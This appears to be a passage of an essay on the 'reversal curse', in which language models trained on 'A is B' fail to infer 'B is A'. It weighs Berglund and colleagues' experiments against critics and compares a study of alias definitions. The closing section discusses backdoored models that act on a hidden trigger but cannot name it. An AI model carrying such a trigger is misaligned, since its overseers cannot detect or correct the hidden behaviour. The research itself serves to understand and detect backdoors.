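Experiment 1 assumes that a model that has learned "A is B" should also come to expect "B is A". Readers disputed this as soon as Berglund, Tong and colleagues announced the result in a forum post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. One pointed out that "the apple is red" doesn't imply "red is the apple". Another checked ten of their own recent tweets containing "A is B", found ten different meanings of "is", and noted that most of the sentences couldn't be reversed. A third objection was that if thousands of people say that A is B and nobody ever says that B is A, a good predictor of text might learn that people avoid the second sentence.

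*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) argues more generally against judging language models by logical rules, because whether an inference holds in natural language often depends on the particular words. For example, "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" implies that Bob is less cheerful than Anne, but "Anne is more cheerful than careful" does not imply that careful is less cheerful than Anne.

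Experiment 1 partly avoids the problem because each description should fit only one person. Jeon and colleagues set the same condition. They treat "A is B" as shorthand and require the answer to the reverse question to follow from the original fact. The reader who raised the apple example accepted that people would, rightly, reverse a sentence about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". But this reader thought people do so because they know what a composer is, and that a model would also need a lot of specific knowledge rather than basic logic.

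In the forum discussion, Berglund and colleagues replied that the model's probability for the right name doesn't rise at all, though it should rise somewhat even when the relation can't be reversed. If A mothered B, then B probably knows A, so a model trained on "A mothered B" should give A a higher probability in a sentence about B. This is a good reply, but it still depends on a view of what a model should infer from a sentence it was trained on in only one order.

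This dispute doesn't apply to the instructions. "Answer [question] with [answer]" and "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" mean the same thing, just as "If it rains, take an umbrella" means the same as "Take an umbrella if it rains". In both forms the question is the condition and the answer is the response. The test supplies the condition and checks for the response, so a model trained on AnswerToQuestion only has to follow the instruction, not infer a second statement from it.

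This argument is based on the design of the experiment, and Berglund and colleagues don't make it. They list the change to questions and answers only as one of four attempts to help the models generalize.

The objection about what people write doesn't explain the result either. AnswerToQuestion and QuestionToAnswer both include 100 instructions without a matching example. A model might in principle learn from this that those instructions don't apply, but models trained on QuestionToAnswer still answered more than 80% of those questions correctly. Specific knowledge also matters less, because one rule covers all 1,100 instructions, whatever their subject, while reversing a fact about a composer may require knowing what composers do.

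Experiment 3 weakens the interpretation of the reversal curse as a basic failure of logical deduction, which Berglund and colleagues offer as one perspective but call a simplification. The models failed the instruction test even though it doesn't require them to deduce the converse of anything. Word order can account for the failures in both Experiments 1 and 3. This doesn't prove that the failures have the same cause, but it makes it less likely that the models in Experiment 1 failed because "is" has so many meanings.

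### More help with the pattern

Experiment 1 included 30 facts in both orders to help models with the 60 facts in the test, one for every two. The larger version kept this ratio, with 100 facts in both orders and 200 in only one. A critic could say that this is too few for a model to learn that such facts appear in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expected the models to know the pattern already from pretraining, but thought the models might treat invented facts differently.

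That criticism is much weaker for Experiment 3. In its training data, 1,000 pairs show the model that an instruction predicts its example, and the test covers only 100. This ratio of ten to one is twenty times the ratio in Experiment 1. The pairs with examples also make up about 95% of the documents in AnswerToQuestion, while the facts in both orders made up half of the training documents in Experiment 1. The models still failed to reverse the remaining instructions.

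The examples also help more directly, because they have the same format as the test prompt, whereas Experiment 1 tested the model with wordings it hadn't seen in training. But a model can memorize the examples, so a thousand pairs may teach it no more about the link than thirty would. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that the model just needed more pairs of this kind, at least at the scale of a finetuning dataset. It is little evidence of how a model would do if training made memorization harder.

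### What only Experiment 1 tested

Experiment 1 covers a wider range of models than Experiment 3. Its largest GPT-3 model has nearly six times as many parameters as the largest Llama-1 model in Experiment 3, so the evidence that increasing model size doesn't help comes mainly from the tests on facts.

It also has documented paraphrases. Experiment 3 does not, although the wording of its instructions seems to vary somewhat. This could matter because the models in the earlier chatbot project acted on descriptions only when the training data included paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues found that models were clearly more accurate than an untrained model even when only 10% of the descriptions were paraphrases and the rest were repeats.

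Nobody knows exactly why the paraphrases helped. In the forum discussion, a member of the team said that the paraphrases probably contained the keywords in different orders, but doubted that this alone was enough. One of them, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", puts the task before the chatbot's name. In Experiment 1, every paraphrase of a one-order fact kept the original order, and reversal failed. Paraphrases that kept the answer first would therefore probably not help with instructions either. Freer paraphrases might help, but some would put the question first, giving the model the missing order.

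Experiment 3 has no log-probability test, which is a more important difference because the formal definition of the reversal curse compares probabilities. The experiment shows that the models couldn't use answer-first instructions, but not that this failure met the definition.

Berglund and colleagues also showed that GPT-3 could reverse the celebrity facts when they were in its prompt. They report no such check for Llama-1 and the instructions. A weak model might misread one of the two forms more often, which would explain part of the gap without any difference in recall. That seems unlikely with such simple sentences, and putting the instructions in the prompt would be an easy way to check.

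### Definitions in six orders

The closest independent study is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). It mainly tests whether a model learns to rely more on a source that has been accurate before, but it also varies the order of words in the training text.

They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions that link an alias to a famous person. Each definition consists of a tag that marks the source, an alias such as "xyz", and a name such as "Cleopatra". The tag and the alias are random strings, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. The training data also contains questions that use the alias instead of the name, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". The dataset covers 4,000 people, with six questions about each.

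Training had two stages. The first used definitions together with most of the questions about the same aliases. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that didn't, with 1,000 people in each group. The second stage used new definitions but no questions about them. These definitions resemble the instructions for the held-out pairs in Experiment 3, because the training data states what an alias stands for but includes no examples of its use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the first stage to training on text that contains advice or instructions about how to process other documents.

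The team tried all six orders of the three parts of a definition, with 20 random seeds, each producing new aliases and tags and a new division of the people into groups. The most direct test asked the model whom an alias stood for, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" The model did very poorly in all three orders that put the alias after the person's name. In those orders, the question reverses the order of the definition, as in AnswerToQuestion.

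The result also supports the argument about meaning. These definitions don't contain the word "is", which could be misinterpreted, and random strings have no natural order. The model can learn what the format means only from the training data, where thousands of questions show how to use it.

In a related test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked a model questions about an alias and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to identify the tag in that alias's definition. The classifier succeeded when the tag had come after the alias and failed when the tag had come first. This fits the same pattern, in which an alias gives the model access to what followed it in training but not to what preceded it. Where the classifier failed, however, the model might still store the tag in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

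The appendix describes one apparent exception, which occurs only when the order is person, alias, tag, and only on the ordinary questions about a person's life. After the first stage, the model did about equally well on aliases with reliable and unreliable definitions, as expected if it couldn't reverse either kind. But after the second stage, it did better on new aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one. That looks as if it had used definitions it shouldn't have been able to reverse.

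The learning curves suggest a different explanation. During the second stage, accuracy fell both on aliases with the unreliable tag and on aliases that had never appeared in training. In the other two orders with the alias after the name, accuracy on both groups stayed flat. At least part of the gap therefore comes from a decline, and definitions can't explain the decline on the unseen aliases, which had none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism but don't identify it. The exception is weak evidence that the model learned to reverse anything.

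The unseen aliases also provide a kind of baseline that Experiment 3 lacks. A model can answer some questions correctly without knowing the person, especially questions about gender or occupation, which have few likely answers. Accuracy on unseen aliases shows how often this happens.

The study still differs from Experiment 3 because its definitions identify a person rather than specify an answer. To answer the ordinary questions, the model must also recall something about that person from pretraining. The questions that ask for the name directly don't require this recall, and they show the effect of order most clearly.

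### Models that cannot name their triggers

Models that have learned to act in a certain way when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the prompt often can't name the trigger when asked. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the reversal curse, because the trigger comes before the behaviour in training, while the question describes the behaviour and asks for the trigger. Reversed training data reportedly helped larger models, but Shen and colleagues found that it barely helped two smaller ones. They suggest that small models may lack the necessary reasoning ability and that the triggers in their study were harder to identify than those in earlier work, so the order of trigger and behaviour in training may be only part of the problem. These models learned from demonstrations of the behaviour, not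 written instructions, so they are only a loose parallel to Experiment 3.
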